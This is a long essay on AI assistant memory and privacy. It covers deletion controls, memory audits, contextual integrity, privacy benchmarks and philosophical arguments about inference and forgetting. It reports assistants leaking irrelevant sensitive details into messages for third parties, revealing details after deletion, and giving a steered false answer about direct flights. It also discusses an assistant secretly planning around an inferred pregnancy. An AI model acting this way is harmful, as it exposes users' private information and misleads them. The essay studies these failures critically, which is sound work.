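Suppose the user who asked for dinners without alcohol or raw fish wants ChatGPT to forget that diet. Saved memories are separate from chats, so OpenAI tells users to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for the same information. If the user mentioned the diet while planning the work trip, the user has to delete that chat too. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading it in future but doesn't delete old chats that used its contents. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

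Switching off ChatGPT's memory does less than a user might expect, because past chats stay in the history and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches memory on again. Users who still have a separate setting for chat history can turn it off. OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay in the history.

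Deleting only the sentence that revealed something may not work either. In one conversation in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), the opening messages reveal where the user is, but even without them, the location can be worked out from two later messages. Asking the assistant to delete a memory is also unreliable. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that requests to delete or edit memories usually failed, so it recommends pages where people can delete entries themselves.

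For commercial assistants, the most direct evidence comes from *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026). In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. During ordinary conversations, they gave each assistant details about two invented people. The details covered 83 attributes and were unusual enough that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They later deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute directly. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7 percent of its answers, Copilot in 23.8 percent, Replika in 13.4 percent and Claude in 0.6 percent. Gemini gave none, although it revealed a few details under trickier questioning.

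These figures come from only two invented people, and a 48-hour wait can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. Still, a user who deletes everything on Monday and finds on Wednesday that ChatGPT still has information about an illness has good reason to doubt that the delete button works. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed suspected, without running any test, that deleted memories stayed in the company's database.

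### What the memory page leaves out

Users have to find a remembered detail before they can delete it. In its help article, OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out a detail because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for a summary, or comes from a source that the page doesn't display individually, but doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive details count as unsuitable, the summary would omit some of the details that users most need to check. The list of sources under an answer can also be incomplete.

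Jarin and colleagues measured the gap by deleting the chats but keeping the memories. They compared the attributes each assistant showed on its memory page with those it revealed when asked about them one at a time. On average, the page showed about 21 percentage points fewer attributes than the answers did. ChatGPT's page showed about 40 percent of them, while ChatGPT revealed about 71 percent when asked directly. Claude's page and answers matched. Gemini's page showed none of the attributes, but the test predated Google's memory summary. Part of ChatGPT's gap may come from slow deletion of the chats, since some details survived even after the researchers deleted everything.

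### Dashboards that show the user model

Even a complete list of stored entries would leave out the conclusions a model draws during a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a system that displays some of them. It worked with Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. As the user typed, TalkTuner showed the model's guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat.

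To find these guesses, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with pretend users whose traits they had chosen. They added an unfinished sentence to each, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each category, such as "older adult", they then trained a simple classifier called a linear probe:

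*p* = σ(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩)

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 activations from one layer of the model, and *θ* is a list of weights learned from the conversations. The angle brackets mean multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns that total into a value *p* between 0 and 1, which the dashboard displays as a confidence percentage. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations held back from training.

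Users could also change a guess. The software then replaced *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is a direction linked to the chosen trait and *N* sets the size of the change. This changed the answers, sometimes for the worse. When asked about flights to Hawaii, Llama 2's answer had included both direct and connecting ones. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

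Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the model's predictions of their age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time, and over the whole conversation they were more accurate for men than for women. Participants rated their desire to see the user model 6.11 out of 7 on average, and wanted the controls almost as much. One man saw that the model had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting didn't match who she was.

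The dashboard let these users object to something that no list of stored entries would have shown, but it also made five of them uncomfortable. Another user pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark themselves as poor to correct the model. All 19 users had degrees and most were students or researchers, so the high ratings may not hold for people with less interest in how a chatbot works. The probes could also find only the four traits the researchers had picked in advance.

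Later projects try to remove that last limit. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders, separate programs that read a model's activations and report what it has inferred about the user. For example, a model might infer that the user is paranoid, which could lead it to reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders did better than asking the model directly. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an application called Latent Mirror, which would show an inferred illness next to the passages that led to the inference and let the user change it. It is only a design so far. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) instead displays the model's own personality traits as a conversation goes on.

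Displaying a guess about the user can also reveal it to anyone else who sees the screen. An assistant could keep such guesses on a separate page, but then fewer users would see them.

### Better defaults and fewer decisions

Supporters of user choice can reply that these failures are faults in today's products. Companies could make the memory page complete, make deletion work and ask before saving. Asking might not burden users much. The donors with entries in Dash and colleagues' audit had about 32 each, and those in Garimella's had about 16, so approving every entry would have taken the average user a few dozen clicks in total. But asking for approval works only if the system saves separate notes. Dreaming repeatedly rewrites the whole memory, so there is no single moment when the user could approve an entry.

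Xu and colleagues propose letting users make one decision that covers many cases. They argue that existing controls work at the wrong level or the wrong time. Turning memory off also loses the useful entries, deleting entries requires finding them first, and a temporary chat helps only those who know before they start that they will say something private. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose once which of the 15 kinds of information to keep out of memory. It then leaves out any conversation containing a chosen kind, though the assistant can still use the information in that chat. Users can make exceptions. Fifteen people who compared FENCE with deleting entries afterwards found FENCE easier to use and understand, and trusted it more.

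All 15 people had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something, so they were likely to welcome the idea. FENCE also blocks whole conversations, so if a user mentioned a new address in a chat about a diagnosis, there would be no record of the address. *HEAMS* tested one memory system with and without rules about what to keep, and concluded that the rules gave users some control but didn't fully enforce their wishes.

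A standing rule also relies on inference. To keep pregnancy out of memory, the software has to recognize when a conversation is about pregnancy, and the request for dinners without alcohol or raw fish doesn't mention it. The software can only keep that request out of memory by guessing that the user is pregnant, which the user may not have wanted it to do, and if it stores the request, the rule has failed.

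Defaults would help people who never open the settings, and they matter more than any other control because most people leave them alone. Claude's default of not saving sensitive topics protects even users who don't know about it. But the company still has to choose a default for everyone without asking each user, so it must judge what people would normally expect to happen to a remark about their health that they made to get a recipe.

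## The case for judging by context

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. A landlord expects to see a tenant's finances, and the tax office requires people to report what they earn, but most people don't ask coworkers about their salaries. So calling a salary "private" or "public" wouldn't tell anyone whether to pass it on. In a similar example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

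An assistant built on this view could remember a good deal. But before using a remembered fact, it would have to judge whether the fact belongs in the new conversation, given why the user shared it.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. For example, the condition may be that the subject consents, or that the recipient keeps the information in confidence, pays for it, or gives the same kind of information in return. An analysis that leaves out a parameter can miss a change. People on a street can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching through a street camera. Defending the camera on the grounds that any passer-by could have seen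 the same people misses this difference.

Consider again the user who asks for dinners without alcohol or raw fish and later wants help with a work trip. Suppose the assistant infers that the user is pregnant and says so in an email it sends to a colleague on the user's behalf.

| Parameter | Dinner request | Email about the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The assistant, for the user |
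| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | A colleague |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Foods to avoid | A possible pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | Shared to get a list of dinners | Passed on without the user's agreement |

Only the subject stays the same. The norm in most workplaces is that people announce their own pregnancies when they choose, so the email would be wrong even if the guess were right.

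The type of information changed because the assistant drew a conclusion. Nissenbaum illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had admitted to a murder. Later a guest tells the others that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither is enough alone. For Nissenbaum, the crucial question is whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern what someone can infer from them. They aren't in the dinner example, because people discuss what they eat with almost anyone, and an assistant that applied the norms for food to the inferred pregnancy would treat it far too casually.

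The five parameters don't cover how a recipient uses information, which matters for assistants. If the assistant silently picks shorter flights because of its guess, and only the user sees the itinerary, it hasn't told anyone anything new, but the user may still object to the guess shaping the plan. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has argued for adding use as a parameter. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, on the grounds that one company can get another's data by buying that company. But most personalization happens between an assistant and its own user, so for assistants the added parameter would often be the one that matters most.

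### Why neither full memory nor one switch is enough

An assistant that remembers everything and uses it anywhere changes the transmission principle of every remark, because something the user says for one purpose becomes available for all purposes. The persistent cough in Zaman and Hoque's audit is an example. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers a user who shares medical information to get health advice and whose assistant later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague. The user may have volunteered the information and even switched memory on. The violation happens when the information moves into a setting with different norms, so looking only at how the company collected it would miss the problem.

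A single switch doesn't help much with this. Turning it on lets the medical detail into the email, and turning it off to keep that detail out also keeps a nut allergy out of a recipe. Nissenbaum thinks people who equate privacy with secrecy make this all-or-nothing mistake in general. If privacy meant stopping information, people would have to give up some privacy whenever they wanted anything useful. But the allergy can reach the recipe without any loss of privacy if privacy means that information flows appropriately.

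Nissenbaum also criticizes "notice and choice", which treats any use of data as acceptable once people have been notified and given a chance to refuse. Consent still matters under contextual integrity, but only as one transmission principle among many, and this is the main disagreement with the view that each user should decide. Norms about information also serve purposes beyond the wishes of the person concerned. Patients who fear that their doctor will talk may lie or stay away, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can justify telling health officials about a patient's infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

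Contextual integrity can therefore help people who appear in someone else's memory file, such as the pregnant wife in Garimella's example. An assistant that followed the norms would have to consider that the information is about her, whatever her husband had agreed to.

### What disabled users tell assistants

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, used the theory to analyse interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, including blind people, wheelchair users, and people with hearing loss, chronic illness or mental health conditions. Disabled people often have to decide how much to tell an employer or a stranger to get the help they need, so the participants had thought about disclosure more than most users.

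Participants were selective about the type of information they shared. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it. One blind participant tells assistants to avoid asterisks and other stray punctuation. Another participant had mentioned their wheelchair when asking for accessible outings, but had never named their condition because it didn't seem necessary. People gave a diagnosis when the question was medical, or when they hoped the name would save them from listing everything it implied. This didn't always work. One participant named a condition that makes standing impossible, and the assistant still warned against standing up too quickly.

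Participants differed over whom they saw as the recipient, because a message to an assistant reaches both the software and the company behind it. Six thought mainly of the software and found it easier to talk to than people, since it needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. Drivers had canceled rides for one of the six after learning that the passenger was blind. Three participants thought mainly of the company and told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted. Two of those three were among the lightest users, so inexperience may explain part of the difference. But a much larger 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, fits the pattern. Sixty percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents would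 if the images went to a technology company.

Memory changed the transmission principle, and participants had mixed feelings about it. Seven welcomed it because they no longer had to explain themselves in every chat, which matters more to someone who types slowly. But assistants also brought up what participants had said when it wasn't relevant. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever it recommends a glass of water in the evening, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The same participant asked where to have dinner with a friend and was told that the idea didn't fit a diet discussed elsewhere. An assistant recorded that another participant, who does research for clients, worked for the clients' organizations.

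In these examples the assistant was talking to users about their own information, so secrecy wasn't the problem. Two participants judged such reminders by relevance. One of them also wanted the assistant to mention the earlier remark and explain why it was bringing it up. A user can't judge a fact's relevance when first stating it, because that depends on later conversations. The participant with the caregivers made this point about a proposed control that would ask, for each message, whether to remember something. Asked to specify when a fact should apply, the participant said, "I can't define that." Four of the eight people who discussed the control rejected it, for different reasons. One wouldn't have noticed it, and another didn't want an assistant to remember anything.

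Some participants also wanted fixed rules. One said an assistant shouldn't remember information about reproductive health, and another said the same about all medical information. Judging by context can't replace such rules for users who don't want the information stored at all.

Participants already did some of the sorting by hand. The participant with caregivers used separate assistants for business and personal life, because adding a missing connection was easier than removing a wrong one. Most users probably wouldn't go to this trouble, and these 12 participants were unusually experienced with technology. The interviewer, who is also disabled, proposed the control designs and sometimes offered examples from her own life, which may have shaped some answers.

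### CIMemories and the wrong details in the right message

These participants wanted assistants to make fine judgments about relevance. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can make such judgments when writing to other people. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 attributes covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. The model received all of a person's attributes as memory entries, in a format copied from ChatGPT, and then wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. Another model listed the attributes that each message fully revealed.

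To score the messages, the researchers needed to know which attributes belonged in each one. That meant labeling more than 60,000 pairs, too many to do by hand, so they used GPT-5. They had it answer ten times as each of three characters based on Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a "fundamentalist" who distrusts organizations that ask for data, a "pragmatic" who weighs each case, and an "unconcerned" person who shares readily. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. For a typical task, this left about 7 attributes that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. They didn't score the remaining 56 or so.

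Their main measure counts an attribute as a violation if the model reveals it even once where it doesn't belong. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing the attribute in one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of a disclosure in each message, *p*, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one over 40 messages is about 33 percent. A landlord who has learned something can't unlearn it, so it makes sense that the score can only rise as people use the model more, even though this makes it look severe.

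GPT-5 revealed 0.1 percent of the attributes inappropriately after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran every prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1 percent, because the model revealed different attributes each time. A user who found nothing inappropriate in one draft would learn little about the next. The table gives the five-run results for all eight models, along with their completeness (the share of needed attributes that their messages included).

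| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more than half of what its messages needed. Some of the violations are hard to defend under any norm. One message to an emergency room listed a withheld bonus of $3,500, and another to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence. More often, models drew on the right area of the user's life but shared too many details from it. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82 percent of the financial details the office needed and revealed 14 percent of those it didn't.

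Asking GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced violations but also made it leave out more of the needed information. Letting a model reason before answering worked better in the one pair of models the researchers compared, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness.

The percentages depend on a setup that encouraged sharing. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a "complete message" and told the model that the memories "should be considered" in writing it. They also included every memory in the prompt, whereas ChatGPT now searches its memory first. In practice, users may also catch a bad sentence before sending it. The companies have since released newer models, so the figures aren't a guide to the ones people use today.

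A separate concern is that the labels came from GPT-5. Mireshghallah and colleagues relied on earlier findings that language models either agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. If GPT-5 was more cautious here, most people would accept some of the flows it labeled as violations. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have had an advantage because it was scored against its own judgments. Keeping only the unanimous labels reduces both problems, since even the character who shares readily had to object.

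### PersistBench and OP-Bench on irrelevant memories

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on a task closer to the bottle cap complaint. In PersistBench, the answer goes back to the user, and the model has to keep memories from one area of life out of a question about another. The researchers call this failure cross-domain leakage, and the median failure rate was 53 percent. The median was 97 percent on a second set of cases, where a stored belief or trait could sway an answer that should have been neutral, although models also agreed too readily in some of these cases without any memories.

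Neither figure measures how often failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that cause them. One model invented memories and a matching question, three others answered, and a judge scored how far the memories had distorted the answers. A search program then produced variations, favouring the cases that had caused the worst failures. The researchers tried the best candidates on three more models to check that the problem wasn't limited to the first three. In the final test, a case counted as a failure if one answer out of three was bad. When the researchers paired the questions with random memories from other cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level.

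PersistBench is more useful for comparing models, because it also includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest leakage rate, 4 percent, but it failed 23 percent of these questions. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4 percent of them but had a leakage rate of about 60 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, with 18 percent leakage and 2 percent failures. Avoiding leakage and using memory when it is needed seem to be largely separate skills, and a model can have both.

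Software could also select memories before the model sees them. In the strictest version that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, which passed on only memories worded much like the question, leakage disappeared, but the models failed 97 percent of the questions that needed a memory. The example of the diver buying a flash trigger suggests that similar wording is a poor guide to relevance, because the question may not mention the camera and housing that matter to the answer.

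*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use memories they don't need. It has 1,700 questions written for 20 users with long conversation histories, and it measures irrelevant personal remarks, sycophancy and repetition. In one case, a user whose memories are about cooking asks for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two standards for sending web pages. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 percent. Some drop was inevitable, since a model with no memories can't bring up cooking, but systems that simply searched past conversations did less harm than more elaborate ones that build a picture of the user.

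To produce each new word, a language model gives different weights, known as attention, to the pieces of text before it. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Memory systems also retrieved entries when none were relevant. These findings suggest that models tend to use a memory simply because it is present. The evidence is a correlation, and to show that the attention causes the problem, the researchers would have to reduce it and see better answers. If they are right, a model that can identify a bonus as irrelevant to an emergency room could still mention it there because it is in the prompt.

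### Training models to leave things out

*It Takes Two* (2026) introduces a training method called SELFCI that tries to weaken this pull. Let *T* be a task, *A* the information it needs, *D* the information that should stay out, and π the model's probabilities for its possible replies. An ideal model would satisfy

π(· | *A*, *D*, *T*) = π(· | *A*, *T*)

so adding *D* to the prompt would make no difference to the reply. The equation alone makes a poor training goal. When the researchers trained a model to behave as if *D* were missing, it also began leaving out parts of *A*.

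SELFCI therefore trains the model with two teachers, both of them versions of the model itself. One has read explanations of why the task needs each item in *A*, and the other has read explanations of why each item in *D* should stay out. The model writes these explanations, working from labels that come with the training examples. During training, the model learns to match both teachers at once, which moves it towards probabilities proportional to

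π_allow^λ × π_disallow^(1−λ)

The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives the teachers equal weight. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a word scores well only if neither teacher gives it a very low probability.

They tested the method on CIMemories with a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. After 48 tasks, with five attempts at each, the untrained model had inappropriately revealed about 26 percent of the attributes. An earlier method, which rewards good answers, reduced this to about 21 percent, and SELFCI kept it below 5 percent. The model hadn't trained on CIMemories, so it had learned something more general than the answers to that test.

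A model could also get a low violation score by saying very little, but that wasn't the main reason for the improvement on SELFCI's own test tasks. The trained model left out what it should 85 percent of the time, up from 58 percent before training, while its success at including what the task needed fell only from 66 to 64 percent. It did both in 55 percent of cases, up from 36. The gain was smaller when the model acted through tools, where it leaked sensitive information 47 percent of the time, down from 57.

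These results suggest that models can learn to judge context, though they still make many errors. But the results depend on labels that someone had to write. *It Takes Two* uses invented tasks in which each piece of information is marked as allowed or not, and acknowledges that such data may miss the ambiguity of real norms.

### Whether assistants have norms yet

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have mostly tested models against substitutes for norms. They reviewed nine projects that applied contextual integrity to language models, and all nine relied on laws, people's stated preferences, or rules such as sharing only what a task requires. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. Preferences can also conflict with a good norm, as when patients would rather doctors didn't report certain diseases. CIMemories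 appeared later and used another substitute, the simulated opinions of three characters. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that a model's judgment of the same information flow can change when the question is reworded, and asking GPT-5 the same question ten times doesn't guard against that.

A more basic objection is that there may be no settled norms for researchers to find. According to Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, an analysis begins by identifying the social setting and the relationships in it. That is easy in a clinic or a bank, but the same person may ask ChatGPT about a rash, complain to it about a boss and give it a tax form in one evening, and people have no shared idea of whether they are talking to a doctor, a friend or a secretary. The disabled participants didn't agree either. One wouldn't have cared if advice meant for a friend came back tailored to the participant's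 own needs, while another would have found an unrelated reminder off-putting.

Nissenbaum's theory offers a partial answer. It presumes in favour of established norms, but it can also assess a practice that has no precedent. The analyst sets out the five parameters and considers who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. In the pregnancy example, the user might get a safer trip but could unfairly lose a promotion if the guess reached a manager. If people learned that questions about food could resurface at work, they would stop mentioning their restrictions and get worse recipes. These harms count against telling the colleague, but they don't settle whether the assistant may quietly prefer short flights in a plan that only the user will see.

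Many cases are unclear, like the flights. In CIMemories, GPT-5's three characters disagreed on more than a third of the attributes for a typical task, and the benchmark scores only the attributes they agreed on. An assistant that follows clear norms would avoid the worst mistakes, but it would still need a way to handle unclear cases, such as asking the user.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want academics, governments and companies to work out the missing norms through deliberation. Meanwhile, companies are choosing defaults and users are getting used to them. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see established norms as the preferences of the powerful. That criticism is especially strong here, because if enough people come to expect assistants to carry everything from one chat to the next, a company could cite that expectation as the norm.

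## The case for modeling users less

Contextual integrity limits where an assistant may send or use what it knows, but it does less for a user who objects to the assistant inferring something in the first place. Several philosophers have argued that people sometimes owe it to others not to draw conclusions about them, or to forget those conclusions, even if they would never repeat them. Most of these philosophers were writing about neighbours, parents and governments, so it takes care to judge how much of each argument applies to software.

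### What people give away without saying it

A user who asks for dinners without alcohol or raw fish has chosen to disclose a diet. If the assistant concludes that the user is pregnant, it has information the user never chose to share, and the user may not realize that the request gave anything away. Being careful about what one types protects much less against inference than against unwanted disclosure, because people can't hold back a clue without knowing that it is one.

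In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details from ordinary writing. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right about 85 percent of the time on its first guess and 95 percent within three. One commenter had complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 placed the writer there. Using a commercial tool to remove names, places and similar details lowered the scores, but many attributes could still be inferred.

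A random message wouldn't reveal this much, because the scores cover only attributes that human readers were fairly sure about. The researchers couldn't ask the Reddit users for the right answers, so people read the profiles, looked things up and recorded what they could establish. The study therefore compares models with patient human investigators, and the models worked 240 times as fast at about a hundredth of the cost. Few people would spend an hour on a stranger's old comments, so the effort required used to protect much of what those comments reveal.

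Later work extended the finding to pictures and chats. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe and colleagues reported up to 77.6 percent accuracy from photographs posted online. In the TalkTuner trial, Llama 2 guessed users' basic traits with fair accuracy after a few turns of chat. All these models are now old, and current ones are probably better at inferring such traits. Organizations that follow standard privacy advice may not be ready for this. In *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework* (2024), Landis and Kroll examined the controls that go with a widely used framework from the US standards agency and found them insufficient for managing the risk from inferences.

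### Respect for people as choosers

Stanley Benn's 1971 essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* considers two people who go into the bushes expecting that nobody will see them. Benn argues that a hidden watcher wrongs them even if the watcher does no further harm. In his view, a person is a chooser, someone who acts on an understanding of their own situation, and the watcher secretly makes that understanding false. The couple decide how to behave in the mistaken belief that they are unseen. If the watcher steps into the open, the deception ends, but the couple now have to see themselves as someone else's spectacle, which they didn't choose either.

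In the work trip example, Benn's argument most clearly rules out using the guess in secret. If the assistant hides long flights because it thinks the user is pregnant, the user compares the remaining flights, wrongly believing that these are all the options. Llama 2's false answer about flights to Hawaii, in the TalkTuner experiment, would mislead a user in the same way. Mentioning the guess would end the deception, but it would also show the user that the assistant searches recipe requests for clues. Benn's argument therefore counts to some extent against making the inference at all, unless the user has agreed to it.

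Philip Pettit's theory of respect supports a similar conclusion. Pettit thinks people respect each other by treating each other as partners in conversation, which means offering reasons instead of producing beliefs and intentions by whatever means work. An assistant that followed this theory would ask users whether they have any needs it should plan around, and wouldn't steer them based on a guess.

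Julie Inness doubts that choice is the right foundation for privacy. In *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy*, Inness argues that privacy is control over matters that get their meaning from a person's love, liking or care, and that it expresses respect for people as emotional beings. This view would strongly protect the pregnancy but would hardly cover a guess that the user prefers aisle seats. Benn's argument covers both, but that breadth makes it harder to believe that every hidden guess is a serious wrong.

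### Opacity respect

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Ian Carter argued that respecting people can mean declining to look into and assess their inner capacities, which he called opacity respect. Many philosophers hold that people are moral equals because they can all reason and direct their own lives, but people can do these things to different degrees, so it is unclear why their status should be equal. John Rawls answered that having the ability is like being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is no less inside than one at the centre. Carter asked why anyone should care about being inside the circle and ignore the distances. His answer was that once someone clearly has the minimum ability, others should treat them as opaque and not measure how much more they have. A state that gives every adult one vote, without testing anyone's judgment, respects people in this way.

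Pregnancy isn't a capacity of this kind, so opacity respect in Carter's sense doesn't forbid the assistant to infer it. It does forbid the further inference that a tired and anxious pregnant user can't weigh up a complicated itinerary and should get a simple one with the hard choices already made. It would also count against an assistant that judged a writer's intelligence from a badly spelled essay.

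Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, use "opacity" more widely to mean the gap between the self that people present and the self they conceal. In that sense, the pregnancy does count. They draw on the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni's work on equality to argue that people form a sense of self by moving back and forth between how others define them and how they define themselves. A system can predict what someone wants without involving that person in this process. They describe software that detects rising anger and removes its cause before the person feels angry. A parent might have a calmer evening but miss the chance to compare the anger with the kind of parent they want to be. They also cite an Amazon patent with a drawing of a woman who seems ill or upset and a voice assistant that offers her a recipe for chicken soup.

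Delacroix and Veale suggest that in the long run such profiling could fall under what Sangiovanni calls social cruelty, a category that includes torture and slavery. That is hard to accept when the profiling only personalizes a soup recipe, and they don't provide measurements showing that personalization has weakened anyone's sense of self. Their narrower point, that profiles can be self-fulfilling, is easier to defend. If the assistant keeps planning restful trips for a user it has profiled as pregnant, the user will take restful trips, and its records will then seem to support the profile. Hildebrandt, whose earlier work Delacroix and Veale build on, argues in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* that the right to privacy should protect what is incomputable about a person.

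### Choosing what each relationship knows

James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that even people with nothing embarrassing to hide have a reason to want privacy. People behave differently with a spouse, a boss and a friend, and those differences are part of what makes the relationships distinct. Rachels linked control over information to "our ability to create and maintain different sorts of social relationships" (quoted in Malloggi, 2017). Without that control, a person would have to behave much the same way with everyone.

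For the pregnant user, the argument mainly rules out mentioning the guess where a colleague could see it. It also counts against an assistant using, as a secretary, what the user told it as a cook. It is a weaker objection to making the guess at all. Telling a sister first makes her special, and that may still be true if software had already worked out the pregnancy. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that intimacy could survive even a large loss of privacy, because people could still choose which facts to acknowledge openly and with whom. An assistant that guessed but waited for the user to raise the subject would leave the user that choice.

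In *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the morality of privacy, Munch (2021) thinks Rachels was right about relationships but gave an argument that fails. In Munch's repaired version, people use their agency to commit to a relationship's norms when they enter it, and others who ignore those norms fail to respect that choice. This version is harder to apply to assistants because users disagree about whether an assistant is a friend, a secretary or a tool.

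### A duty to forget

Even a guess that was harmless when the assistant made it can do harm later. *The Importance of Forgetting* (Basu, 2022) argues that people have a moral duty to forget some things about each other, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own identity, and that identity depends partly on the stories others hold about them. In Basu's example, parents keep thinking of their child in terms of the future they imagined before the child came out. The parents may do nothing hurtful, but they wrong the child by holding on to the old story. The early American juvenile courts followed similar reasoning when they destroyed records so that young offenders could start adulthood without them.

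Basu distinguishes three forms of forgetting, each with a counterpart in an assistant's memory. No-trace forgetting removes the information. Basu doubts anyone can fully achieve it, because copies of a record tend to survive in other offices. Similarly, ChatGPT still gave some details after Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything. Archival forgetting leaves the information in place but makes it harder to reach. Europe's top court required something like this in 2014, after Mario Costeja González objected that searches for his name brought up old notices about the forced sale of his home. The notices stayed online, but Google had to remove its links to them. Siloing keeps a memory separate from the rest of a person's thinking, as when someone sees a friend humiliated and never lets it affect how they treat the friend.

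Suppose the guess was right and the pregnancy then ended in a miscarriage. Under Basu's argument, the assistant would have a duty not to keep the entry in active use or mention it when the user next plans a trip. Basu calls the duty prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override it, and a later question about a medicine might be one. Siloing could serve both needs, but only if the software keeps the entry out of the prompt. Telling a model to ignore an entry it can still read is a poor substitute, because the models in PersistBench and OP-Bench often used memories that were irrelevant to the question.

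Basu also takes a more practical example from the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. Airlines once kept no record of passengers' food and seating choices because asking again cost less than storing the answers. Cheap storage has removed that reason to forget, the subject of Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009). He argues that for most of history people forgot without trying and remembering took effort and money, but that digital storage, search and networks have reversed this. The book begins with Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who was refused her teaching certificate after an online photograph captioned "drunken pirate" came to light. Mayer-Schönberger thinks that people whose past is always available will grow cautious about what they say and will find it harder to change because others judge them by who they used to be.

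His best-known remedy is an expiry date, which people would set when they save something. For the dinner request, that might be a few months. An expiry date limits how long information is kept, but doesn't stop an assistant from inferring, using or mentioning it before then. Dreaming updates an entry about a past trip but keeps it, whereas an expiry date would remove it. But users would have to predict how long a fact will matter, and one of the disabled participants in Taheri and colleagues' interviews found a similar question impossible to answer.

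### Whether an inference can wrong someone

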